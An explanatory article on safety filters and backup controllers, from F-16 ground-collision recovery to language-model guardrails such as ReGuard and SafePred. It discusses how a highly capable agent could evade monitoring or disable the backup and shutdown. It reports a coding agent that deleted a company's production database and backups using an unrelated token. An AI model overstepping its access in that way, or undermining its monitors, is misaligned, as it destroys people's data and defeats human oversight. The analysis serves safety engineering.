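# Limits of backup controllers for open-ended and highly capable AI agents

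## What a backup controller is and what it needs

A backup controller is a simple, trusted policy that takes over from a capable but untrusted one before harm becomes unavoidable. A policy is any rule for choosing an action in a given situation, and it can come from a pilot's training, an autopilot's code or a neural network. The untrusted policy, called the task policy, does the work. A monitor checks each action the task policy proposes, and a switching rule hands control to the backup controller when the monitor rejects one. Control engineers call this arrangement a safety filter, or run-time assurance, and use it when nobody can prove in advance that the task policy will act safely.

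The design has saved lives. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The task policy here was the human pilot, and the backup was one fixed manoeuvre that neither had nor needed information about the mission.

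The design suits aircraft, cars and robots because engineers can identify their dangerous states, predict how they will move and calculate how late the backup can take over. All of this is harder for AI agents that also act through software, markets and institutions, and some agents may be capable enough to interfere with the takeover. Whether the design works for AI agents depends on its assumptions, which are easiest to find in the proof that it works.

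### The Simplex architecture

The classic backup controller design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can verify Bubble Sort, which is slow, but cannot verify a complicated fast sorter. They run the fast one first, inside a wrapper that lets it reorder the items but not change, add or delete any. A short check then tests whether the output is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program exceeds its time limit, Bubble Sort sorts the items instead.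 The final output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that even a human could take the fast program's place.

A checker can inspect a sorting program's output before anyone uses it, but a command to an aircraft's control surfaces often can't be tested this way. Simplex instead checks whether the aircraft, after obeying the command, would still be in a condition that the simple controller can handle. If so, Simplex allows the command without establishing that it is correct. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal control software is new and elaborate. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which have more than 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

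In the traditional version, the backup keeps control once it takes over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues add a rule for returning control to the task policy. They also retrain that policy while the backup is in control, penalizing the kind of action that caused the switch. The choice of rule for switching back affects how much work gets done but not safety, provided the original check still applies to every action afterwards.

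### The safe set and the switching rule

The state x of a system is everything about it that affects its future. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. At each step, the controller in charge picks an action u, a disturbance d (wind, worn parts, model errors) also affects the system, and the next state is f(x, u, d). The dynamics model consists of the function f and a set D of the disturbances that engineers consider possible.

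The failure set F contains the states that count as harm. A monitor that checks only whether the next state lies outside F detects danger too late. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that physical systems have inertia. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

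The monitor therefore works with a smaller region, the safe set S. Let b(x) be the action that the backup controller would take in state x. Then S is a safe set for that backup if

- no state in S is also in F, and
- for every x in S and every d in D, the next state f(x, b(x), d) is again in S.

The backup can keep the system inside S forever under any permitted disturbances. S depends on the backup; better brakes, for example, give a larger S. Under the resulting switching rule, the task policy's action u runs in state x only if f(x, u, d) lies in S for every d in D. Otherwise, the backup's action b(x) runs.

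A system that starts in S and obeys this rule never enters F, which we can prove by induction. Suppose the system is in S at some step. If the monitor allows the task policy's action, the next state is in S, because the monitor allows only actions that keep the system in S. If the monitor rejects the action, the backup acts, and the next state is in S by the second property above. Since the system starts in S, it stays in S at every step, and by the first property no state in S is a failure.

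The argument does not depend on how the task policy works or what its objective is. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) prove a more general version that holds for all possible task policies, and use it to derive the guarantees of several safety methods that were invented separately. They also observe that the backup may never act, since the rule only preserves the option of using it.

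A safe system may not be useful. A robot that never moves has a valid safe set, but Hsu and colleagues note that customers may return it. They also describe early self-driving prototypes that would settle for the off-ramp after failing to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway. Much of the research aims to enlarge the safe set S so that the backup interferes less.

### A car and an obstacle

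In one example, a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The failure set contains every state in which the car has reached the obstacle and is still moving. The backup controller brakes as hard as it can. A vehicle braking from speed v at constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). Phan and colleagues use the same formula for a small rover. At 5 m/s², the car needs 400/10 = 40 metres to stop.

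Suppose the brakes take effect half a second after the decision to switch. At 20 m/s the car covers another 10 metres in that time, so the switch must come at least 50 metres before the obstacle. That is the whole system's point of no return, and it comes well before a driver would see anything wrong. The 50-metre figure assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay. If the task policy is accelerating at 3 m/s² when the monitor rejects its action, the car reaches 21.5 m/s before the brakes take effect and needs nearly 57 metres in total. The check therefore has to cover what the task policy can still do during the handover.

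If the road is wet and the brakes give only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to brake plus the 10 for the delay, or 60 in total. The monitor is still set for 5 m/s², so it switches 50 metres from the obstacle. After the delay the car has 40 metres left, and it hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 4 × 40) = √80, about 9 m/s, or more than 30 kilometres per hour. Every component works as designed, but the car still crashes because the actual deceleration is a fifth lower than the model's figure.

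If the engineers had put the uncertainty into D, by stating that the brakes slow the car by between 4 and 5 m/s², the rule would have switched to the backup at 60 metres and the car would have stopped on both roads. But on every dry day, the backup would take over 10 metres earlier than necessary.

### The six conditions

Together, the proof and the car show that the design depends on six conditions, each of which supports a particular step of the argument.

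The last line of the proof, that no state in S is a failure, requires *a stated failure set*. The guarantee covers only the harms in F. If F omits being hit from behind, the backup will brake hard even with a lorry close behind the car, and the theorem will still hold. The designers of Auto GCAS took this risk seriously enough to rank "do no harm" above preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues list some of the resulting requirements, including that the automatic recovery must not start during aerial refuelling or when the aircraft is flying too slowly. People can write such a list for a fighter jet because they know a great deal about the situations it encounters.

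*A known safe set* is needed for the induction's first step, that the system starts in S, and for the step in which the backup keeps it there. For a car, the starting point for this set is obvious, since a parked car stays parked. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so engineers use circles that it can fly indefinitely, and for spacecraft they use safe orbits. Enlarging the set is hard. Exact numerical methods need computing time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Hsu and colleagues put their practical limit at about six. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) recommends learned approximations for larger systems. However, the induction needs a set that is proven safe, and a neural network's estimate of S does not by itself provide that guarantee.

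Both branches of the proof contain the phrase "for every d in D", so both depend on *a dynamics model*. Hobbs and colleagues note that when the real system deviates significantly from the model, guarantees derived from the model are invalid. Widening D makes such deviations less likely, but in the extreme case, which Hsu and colleagues mention in a footnote, the model allows any next state. Such a model is always true but useless, because failure can follow from every state and the safe set is empty. A usable model has to rule out some next states, and do so correctly.

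The proof splits into two cases according to whether the proposed action would take the system out of S, so determining which case applies requires *a monitor that can observe the relevant state*. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers have access to the full state. With worse sensors, the monitor can consider every state that fits the observations and allow an action only if it would be safe from all of them. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) covers the case in which an estimate becomes unreliable during operation. The monitor detects this, and the recovery policy then uses only the measurements that remain trustworthy. A monitor that is too cautious can also cause problems. One pilot told the researchers who studied Auto GCAS that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

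The proof covers the backup only if it takes over from a state in S, so the system needs *a switch before the point of no return*. *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for safe robots, builds this into its timing. Its decision module runs once every period Δ and checks two periods ahead, so that the safe controller can act at least once before the system can leave the safe set. For the car, a period of a quarter of a second would mean checking half a second ahead, which at constant speed is the same 10 metres as before.

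The remaining requirement is *lasting authority*. The induction assumes that whenever the rule calls for b(x), the system carries out b(x), at this step and at every later one. Sha breaks this requirement into three properties that engineers should verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, the simple component runs on time, and it functions correctly despite every fault that the engineers have allowed for. One of his group's projects puts the trusted controller directly into hardware, where a failing operating system cannot affect it. The switch needs the same scrutiny. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, warns that the logic for handing over between redundant systems introduces its own failure modes, which research on safety algorithms tends to neglect.

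In the theorem, "all possible task policies" means all possible ways of choosing u. The theorem does not cover a task policy that can do anything besides choose u, such as rewriting the monitor or cutting the brake line, even if its abilities are modest.

Such a guarantee means that a specified class of failures will not occur under specified conditions. The automotive industry calls these conditions the operational design domain, and they may include the type of road, the weather and the time of day. A common complaint is that absolute safety is impossible, which Hsu and colleagues rightly call a misinterpretation of the guarantee. But whoever writes the specification still has to get the failures and conditions right.

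### Checking the backup at run time

Simplex requires engineers to verify the backup controller before deployment, for every state in which it might have to take over. If the dynamics and constraints are linear, a standard calculation produces a suitable controller. Mehmood and colleagues write that no direct method exists for nonlinear systems, and that this has kept Simplex from wider use. Their alternative, Black-Box Simplex, checks each of the backup's plans while the system runs instead of verifying the controller in advance.

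At each step, the task policy proposes a command. The backup controller then proposes a sequence of commands that starts with that one and continues with a recovery. The monitor simulates the sequence or, if there are disturbances, computes all the states it might lead to. It accepts the sequence only if the system would avoid failure throughout, and would still avoid it if the last command repeated forever. An accepted sequence replaces the stored one, and the system executes the new sequence's first command. If the monitor rejects the sequence or runs out of time, the system continues with the stored one.

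In the car example, suppose the monitor runs every quarter of a second and the brakes have no delay. At 51 metres from the obstacle, the proposed plan is to hold speed for a quarter of a second, then brake to a stop and stay there. This takes 5 + 40 = 45 metres, so the monitor accepts it. At 46 metres, the same plan still fits, with a metre to spare. At 41 metres, it no longer fits, so the monitor rejects it. The car then follows the rest of the previous plan, which is to brake now, and stops one metre from the obstacle.

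The proof is again an induction, this time over the stored sequence. The engineers must supply a safe initial sequence, and only another safe sequence can replace it. The backup can be an unverified neural network, and it can be wrong some of the time. In one case study, fifteen F-16s controlled by neural networks have to cross a circle. Two of the aircraft collide when the networks act alone, but with Black-Box Simplex all fifteen get across at least 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that resembles a roundabout. A second theorem addresses the worry that the monitor might keep the system safe by rejecting everything. It shows that the task policy keeps control the whole time if it proposes only commands from which recovery is possible, and if the backup and monitor find and accept a safe sequence whenever one exists.

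The method needs a dynamics model because the run-time check works by running the model forward. On the wet road, the monitor would still accept the plan at 46 metres and reject the one at 41, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 8.5 m/s. Mehmood and colleagues do not consider the need for an accurate model overly burdensome, because traditional control theory has the same need. That argument is fair for robots and aircraft, but weak for settings where traditional control theory never had a model. The check must also finish in time, and Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues concede in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* that a system with frequent timeouts is a poor candidate for the method.

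### Open-ended domains and highly capable agents

A domain is open-ended when nobody can list its possible states, actions and harms in advance. Managing a company's accounts and giving advice to strangers are open-ended, while braking before an obstacle is not.

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) examines the safety filter in this setting. In one example, a child who is home alone asks a chatbot how to make popcorn, and the chatbot recommends microwaving the kernels in a bowl, which may be metal. To catch this, the failure set needs an entry about metal in microwaves, and the list of such entries is endless. The chatbot may be unable to observe other harms at all, such as the effect of a remark on the person who reads it. The dynamics also now depend on a human mind, and the system lacks information about that person's mental state and habits.

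They propose that the generative model fill the gaps by using common sense to recognise hazards, representing the state of the interaction, and predicting the range of things the person might do next. They then prove a theorem of the same form as the one above, but it concludes that the AI's internal state never enters the set of internal states in which the AI judges that a failure may have occurred. The induction is sound, but it is about the AI's picture of the world, so if that picture leaves out the metal bowl, the harm can happen while the theorem holds. In 2024 Bajcsy and Fisac could say that engineers had built safety filters only for physical systems with a few well-understood variables. Since then, *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) has presented filters that take a text description of the world as input and learn a monitor and a recovery policy from the real outcomes of an agent's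 actions, such as collisions.

Open-endedness thus first affects the failure set, the safe set and the dynamics model. This in turn makes it harder to design the monitor and time the switch, because without a model nobody can tell which parts of the state matter or where the point of no return is. Open-endedness may leave lasting authority intact. For example, a clumsy agent that sends emails on someone's behalf can do harm that nobody foresaw, but its owner can still cut off its access at any moment.

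High capability causes a different problem. Here, an agent is highly capable if it can affect the takeover by predicting what the monitor will reject, shaping what the monitor observes, acting between checks, or removing the backup's power to act. This casts doubt on the monitor, the timing of the switch and especially lasting authority. Intelligence alone does not make an agent highly capable in this sense. A very intelligent controller whose only output is a steering angle, in a car with a separate brake circuit, does not undermine any of the six conditions.

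Engineers can repair the proof formally by including the backup's condition in the state x and counting any state in which the backup has lost its power as a failure. The proof then goes through as before, but the dynamics model must now predict every route by which the agent could reach the backup, including through the computer the backup runs on and the people who maintain it. This is ordinary engineering for a brake circuit, but when an agent can find routes its designers never considered, the model must include those routes too. Even shutdown, the simplest backup, works only as long as the agent has no route to the switch.

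## A learned recovery policy for language-model agents

Most guardrails for language models are classifiers that read a prompt or a proposed output and block it if it looks harmful. Such a guardrail has a monitor and a switching rule, but its only backup controller is refusal. Refusal works well when someone asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions, because nothing happens afterwards. But if an AI agent is driving a car at high speed towards an obstacle and a guardrail blocks its next command, the car still hits the obstacle. *From Refusal to Recovery* uses the driving example to argue that inaction can cause harm, so guardrails must be able to recover from dangerous situations as well as refuse.

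In the proof's terms, refusal is a valid backup only in states where the system stays out of the failure set if the agent does nothing. This is nearly always the case for a chatbot between messages, but rarely for a moving car.

ReGuard, a guardrail built in October 2025, is the most direct attempt to apply the backup controller to language-model agents. It is a small language model that reads a text description of the agent's situation, judges the agent's proposed action and replaces that action if necessary. The researchers who built it tested it in three simulations: driving a car, keeping a shopping cart within a budget and advising a driver.

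### The safety value function

ReGuard needs a margin function ℓ(s), which measures how far state s is from failure. The margin is positive while the system is safe and negative once it has failed. In the driving simulation it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and in the shopping simulation it is the budget minus the cart total.

The safety value is the best worst-case margin that any policy can achieve from now on:

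V(z) = max over policies π of [ min over times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t) ]

Here z is the agent's internal representation of the text it has read and the actions it has taken. The minimum over future time gives the system's closest approach to failure, and the maximum is over policies, so V corresponds to the policy that keeps this closest approach as far from failure as possible. Some policy can avoid failure forever exactly when V ≥ 0. The states with V ≥ 0 are therefore the largest possible safe set, which is the safe set of the best possible backup.

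In one of the shopping runs, for example, the cart holds seven items that cost $469.89 in total, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. The cart starts over budget, so only the margin at checkout matters. The table shows this run with an unguarded agent, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The item prices and cart totals come from *From Refusal to Recovery*, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

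| Click | Item removed | Cart total | Lowest total still possible at checkout | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | $469.89 | $31.46 | $18.54 |
| 1 | $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 | $18.54 |
| 2 | $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 | $18.54 |
| 3 | $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 | −$0.99 |
| 4 | $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 | −$68.98 |
| 5 | $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 | −$68.98 |

The agent could no longer recover after its third click, which removed a cheap item that it needed to keep. Even the best two remaining items then cost 99 cents too much. The cart total fell with every click, so it didn't show the mistake.

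A simpler monitor might allow an action only if it leaves the cart within budget. That monitor would reject the first four removals even in a successful run, because the total stays above $50 until the fifth. *SiLR* (2026), a proposal for checking the actions of tool-using agents, says more generally that testing each action against the final condition preserves safety but deadlocks any recovery that takes several steps. The safety value avoids the deadlock because it measures what the agent can still achieve.

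### Training the monitor and the recovery policy together

Let Q(z, a) be the safety value if the agent takes action a now and then recovers as well as possible. The guardrail's monitor allows the task policy's action if its Q is positive. Otherwise, the recovery policy takes the action with the highest Q. If training succeeds, the monitor switches to the recovery policy while that policy can still prevent the failure.

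The researchers train Q by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error in a simulator. Standard reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, so a good hour can make up for a bad minute. Safety does not work that way, and the update rule keeps the worst moment instead:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s′) + γ min{ ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

The primes mark the next step, and γ is 0.99. The term in braces is the smaller of the margin in the next state and the best value the agent can reach from there. The small weight on the next margin makes repeated updates converge on a single answer.

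The model is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a score, and the researchers train these scores to serve as Q. To keep the model's language coherent during training, they allow only tokens to which the original model assigns a high probability. The usual method, penalising the model for straying from the original, would shift the scores, and a score of zero has to mark the boundary between safe and unsafe. Training took 66 hours on one consumer graphics card for driving and 150 hours for shopping. The guardrail does not need access to the weights of the agent it protects, so the same one can protect several agents.

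The method differs from the proof in two ways. First, the general equation for V averages over the possible next states, whereas the proof covers every disturbance in D. The researchers mention a worst-case version in a footnote, and the difference disappears in the driving simulation, where each action has exactly one outcome. Second, and more importantly, Q is a learned estimate. The researchers acknowledge that they offer no formal guarantee, and suggest that statistical tests of the finished controller could provide one.

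### Driving

The car moves at a constant 10 metres per second along a road with two round obstacles. Every half second, the agent reads a description of the car's position and chooses to steer left, right or straight ahead. The car has no brakes, so the agent cannot prevent a collision by refusing to act.

In the first test, the recovery policy drove the car for the entire run and reached the end of the road safely 77.3% of the time. A version that received the car's exact position and heading instead of text set the ceiling at 85.2%, so working from text lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. Without any training for the task, GPT-5 on its minimal thinking setting reached 39.5% and GPT-4o reached 31.7%.

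The monitor did less well than the recovery policy. It recognised 99% of safe actions but only 56% of unsafe ones. An action counted as unsafe if ReGuard's own recovery policy, taking over afterwards, would fail to save the car. The monitor thus overestimated how often the recovery policy would succeed and allowed 44% of unsafe actions, whereas the proof requires it to allow none.

ReGuard still did better than a monitor that looks only one step ahead, and the numbers in the agent's instructions show why. Suppose the car is heading for the centre of an obstacle with a 10-metre radius, and its tightest turn has a 12-metre radius. The car misses the obstacle only if the centre of its turning circle is at least 22 metres from the obstacle's centre, so it must start turning at least √(22² − 12²) − 10 ≈ 8.4 metres from the obstacle's edge.

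The car travels 5 metres between decisions. If it is 12 metres from the edge and steers straight ahead, it will be 7 metres away at the next decision, too close to turn. A one-step monitor allows this because the car will not have collided at 7 metres. It also allows the next move, to 2 metres. It rejects only the third move, when the car is already more than 6 metres past the point where steering could have helped. A monitor with an accurate safety value would reject steering straight ahead at 12 metres.

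The researchers built such a one-step monitor by retraining Llama Guard, a safety classifier, on driving examples labelled by whether the next state was a failure. They paired it with a recovery policy that had succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. As a backup for the one-step monitor, the policy barely improved the results because it got control too late.

On its own, the retrained Llama Guard had the lowest failure rate of all the guardrails, including ReGuard. It did this by stopping the simulation before the crash, which the researchers call cheating. A real car would have kept moving. The stopped runs did not count as crashes, but the car had not arrived, and the success rate was no higher than with no guardrail. ReGuard had the highest success rate with each of the three Llama models it protected. A test of a backup therefore needs to count completed tasks as well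 as failures, and to keep the simulation running after the agent stops.

### Shopping and advice

In the shopping tests, ReGuard kept the cart within budget from seven of eight starting carts (87.5%), compared with five (62.5%) for the same small model before training. With so few carts, seven out of eight is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to more than 99%. GPT-4o also succeeded on seven without any recovery training. The researchers suggest that large models may already be able to recover in tasks that are common on the web. If so, a specially trained recovery policy matters most in unfamiliar situations, where reliable training data is also hardest to get.

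In the third experiment, ReGuard no longer has direct control and can only send a sentence of advice to a second language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which plays a human driver. One version of the driver has no persona. The other follows advice only if it sounds urgent, and otherwise does something different from what ReGuard recommends. ReGuard gave advice at 62% of time steps with the first driver and 72% with the second.

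| Simulated driver | Success without ReGuard | Success with ReGuard | Failure without ReGuard | Failure with ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| Listens only to urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% |

These gains are weak evidence of whether ReGuard can find a way out of danger, because its prompt already contained the correct steering action, worked out by the guardrail that saw the true state. ReGuard's job was to persuade the driver, and its training accounted for only part of its success. In a separate test with advice at every step, the untrained model, given the same answers, got the driver without a persona to the end in 82.4% of runs, compared with 84.9% for ReGuard. With the driver who needed urgency, the untrained model succeeded in 42.9% of runs and ReGuard in 53.3%.

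The results are more informative about the backup's authority. Almost half of the second driver's runs still ended badly even when ReGuard had the right answer in its prompt at every step. A backup that can only give advice depends on the listener to follow it, so its dynamics model has to include what will persuade that person.

### What the simulations provided

In all three experiments, the researchers could define failure as a number in advance, and a simulator gave the true outcome of every action. They list both as limitations. Reliable simulators do not exist for many agent tasks, and a guardrail trained for one definition of failure does not adapt to another.

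The failure set is hard to specify even for a shopping task with seven items and a $50 budget. The agent's instructions say that the total cost of the order must not exceed $50, but the margin function counts only the items in the cart, and the simulated page also has a heading for estimating shipping and tax. ReGuard's successful run ended with a cart total of $40.94, so extra charges of more than $9.06 would have broken the instruction while the guardrail still recorded a success. The margin also ignores which items the customer wanted most.

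ReGuard also depends on the description it reads, so if that description omits an obstacle, the agent and the guardrail will both miss it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns about this kind of common-cause failure, in which a safety filter shares the planner's corrupted camera feed or map. It recommends that developers report the sensors a filter depends on, its safe set, its control authority and its maximum delay.

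The comparisons used GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, which were already dated when the study appeared, and GPT-5 with minimal thinking. The poor scores of the untrained models are therefore weak evidence about what current models can do without a special recovery policy. The timing argument holds up better, because a one-step monitor switches too late however capable the model is.

### Forecasts in place of a simulator

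Several projects in 2026 moved to more open domains, where no simulator can calculate the outcomes. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao et al., 2026) protects agents that operate a computer. It replaces the margin function with written safety rules and the simulator with a language model that predicts the consequences of each action. In one example, an agent upgrades the system's Python to get a project running. The upgrade looks harmless, and a guardrail that examines only the current step would probably allow it. But it breaks other programs that need the old version, and the repair may require reinstalling the system.

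With GPT-4o as the agent, SafePred raised the share of tasks that complied with the safety rules from 87% to 99% on OS-Harm, a test of desktop tasks. On WASP, which hides malicious instructions in web pages, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. Task success also rose on both tests. The evidence about delayed harm is weaker because the unprotected agent already complied 93.2% of the time on the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks. Chen and colleagues also found from the failures that the guardrail is limited by the quality of its reasoning and its written rules.

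SafePred has no separate recovery policy. When it rejects an action, it sends the agent an explanation of the risk, and the agent revises its plan and tries again. The task policy therefore serves as its own backup. This is reasonable for the non-malicious agents that Chen and colleagues have in mind, but it gives up the main advantage of the Simplex design, which is that safety never depends on trusting the task policy.

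*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested this approach with newer models. It compared agents that had no forecasts, agents that could consult forecasts and agents whose actions a forecast could block, on digital office tasks and simulated household chores.

Blocking improved safety in the office tasks. For GPT-5.6-Terra, the safety score rose from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100, but task completion fell from 89.8 to 85.2. Across models, blocking used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without forecasts. In the household tasks, the share of chores that agents finished with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell from 28% to 21% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Optional forecasts helped even less reliably than blocking and lowered the office safety score for two of the four models.

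The forecasts got worse the further ahead they looked. Several models missed many more of the risks beyond the current action, although their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. When most actions are harmless, a monitor can have high accuracy and still miss many of the dangerous ones. Missing later risks is a serious weakness in a monitor that has to find the point of no return.

Zhao and colleagues then tampered with the forecasts given to Qwen3.5-27B. When they reversed every risk judgement, so that the guardrail blocked what it should have allowed and vice versa, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, but task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, just as the stopped car in the driving simulation never crashed.

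In another test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanations with irrelevant text but kept the risk judgements. Safety rose by 3.5 points and task completion fell by 10.5. They conclude that the agents were not really using the content of the forecasts. That conclusion may be too strong for this test, since the judgements could still block dangerous actions. The explanations seem to have mattered mostly for finding another way to finish the task, which is what a recovery policy would do.

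They also ran proposed actions in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, and used the real results instead of forecasts. Safety violations still occurred later in the tasks. As in the driving example, an agent can be in a harmless state and already be unable to avoid harm later.

The computation required is another obstacle, and *DreamGuard* (2026) reduces it by replacing the language model's forecasts with a small network that keeps a running estimate of risk. A smaller monitor can run more often, but it still needs some source from which to learn what counts as risk.

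### Three separately certified layers

None of these guardrails comes with a guarantee. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argued in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (May 2026) that no single guardrail could provide one, because the necessary information arrives at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water if anyone needs it and avoid disturbing people who are resting.

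The user layer checks the plan against the instructions, rules and ethical limits before the robot senses its surroundings. It would reject a plan that leaves out the water. The operational layer then checks whether engineers have certified the robot for the current conditions. If a clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, this layer blocks that visit. The functional layer monitors the robot as it moves and, for example, limits the force of its arm when it hands over a glass. Each layer has its own fallback: the user layer can ask for clarification, the operational layer can restrict the plan or call for a human, and the functional layer can correct a movement or stop it.

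Each layer guarantees its result with a certain probability, provided that the layer before it has done its job. Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. Then

P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

This bound holds even if the layers' failures are related. If each layer is 99% reliable, the whole system is at least 97% reliable, so an agent that performs a hundred tasks could have up to three unsafe ones on average. The system's exact reliability is p_U times the probability that the operational guarantee holds given the first, times the probability that the functional guarantee holds given both, so high reliability in one layer cannot make up for low reliability in another.

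The proposal helps identify what ReGuard leaves out. ReGuard checks whether the next click can still lead to a cart under $50. It does not check whether the user meant the $50 to include shipping, which belongs to the user layer, or whether the web page is the kind ReGuard was trained on, which belongs to the operational layer. The claim that every agent needs exactly these three layers is less convincing. They suit a robot, but it is unclear what the functional layer would control for an agent that only files expense claims.

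Estimating the probabilities is a bigger difficulty. Standard statistical methods assume independent trials, but each step an agent takes depends on the previous ones. Engineers must also measure everything again when the developer updates the model. The guarantees can stop holding as conditions drift from those tested. Bensalem and colleagues want guarantees that weaken gradually instead, but this requires a way to measure how much two plans differ in meaning, and nobody has a suitable one.

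If the same language model runs several layers, one flaw can make them all fail together. Bensalem and colleagues treat this as a problem of precision, since their lower bound remains valid but becomes too pessimistic. That is correct when every layer has to work for the system to be safe, but it would not reassure an engineer who relies on one layer to catch another's mistakes. The proposal also does not cover groups of agents that mislead one another, and its three checks may be too slow for fast control. It sets no minimum for how much work the system must get done, so a layer that blocks everything could still be certified.

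### Recovery on a computer desktop

Some evidence from outside ReGuard's simulations supports its use of a separate recovery policy. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents on Linux and Windows desktops can return to an earlier state after an error (*Lost in Recovery*). They took a task that an agent had completed, pushed the agent off course partway through, and let it try to get back. They then replayed the rest of the original actions. They counted the recovery as successful if the task was still completed correctly and the screen matched the earlier one.

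Agents rarely recovered when they carried on with the task. A separate recovery policy, which received the earlier screen and a description of the state to restore, increased the success rate more than tenfold, but poor recovery attempts could derail the task. The replay was necessary because screenshots don't show every change. For example, a hidden configuration file may have changed while the screen looks exactly the same, and a monitor that sees only the screen could wrongly declare the recovery complete.

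Recovery can also remove protections. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) examines agents whose security services fail during a task. An agent may find another way to finish the job that skips the protection the failed service provided, and this improvised detour has had none of the verification that a Simplex backup receives. The paper proposes ARGUS, which keeps a record of the security requirements while the agent replans and checks them again just before any sensitive action. In the paper's enforcement tests, ARGUS prevented every observed loss of protection.

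Bang and colleagues could at least specify the state to restore, but after real harm there may be several candidates. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, describe an agent that installs a malicious update, which makes the computer take part in an attack on other machines. The agent could disconnect the network, undo the update, restore a backup, or wipe the disk and change every password. These options differ in speed, thoroughness and side effects.

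Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons between recovery plans. People tended to prefer fast, targeted plans to thorough ones, but they often disagreed. When two people judged the same pair, their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained on these preferences still produced better recoveries. Based on Elo ratings from human comparisons, people would choose its plans over the unaided agent's about two times in three. Li and colleagues assumed that a separate classifier had already detected the harm, and their recovery policy takes over only after the damage has begun.

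## Undoing the actions of software agents

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and the deletion took nine seconds.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how an agent deleted the storage volume that held the company's live database. The agent was working in the staging environment, where developers test changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting the volume, which was hosted by Railway, using an access token it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes.

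As the agent quoted it to Crane, the relevant rule in its instructions forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them (git is the program most developers use to keep versions of their code). Deleting a volume through a web request is not a git command. Crane reads the rule as covering the deletion anyway, as most people would, but its wording shows how easily a written failure set can miss the case that matters. Crane's larger complaint is that a rule in a prompt is only advice, and that the system receiving the request has to enforce it.

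Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power over the account, but Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, lists narrower kinds that work only for one workspace or project. It says that this token had account-wide access, the broadest kind, and concedes that Railway had not made the choice obvious. A narrower token might not have helped. The Daily WTF, a site about software mistakes, points out that even the narrowest kind can do anything within one environment, so a token for changing production domains can also delete production data.

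The agent could reach the backups because Railway tied them to the volume. Crane quotes the warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". According to Abdelwahab, the agent used an old route into Railway's system that deleted the volume immediately and passed the deletion on to the backups, so that they looked unavailable. A deletion from Railway's dashboard would have taken effect only after 48 hours, and the customer could have cancelled it before then. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site in case a data centre fails.

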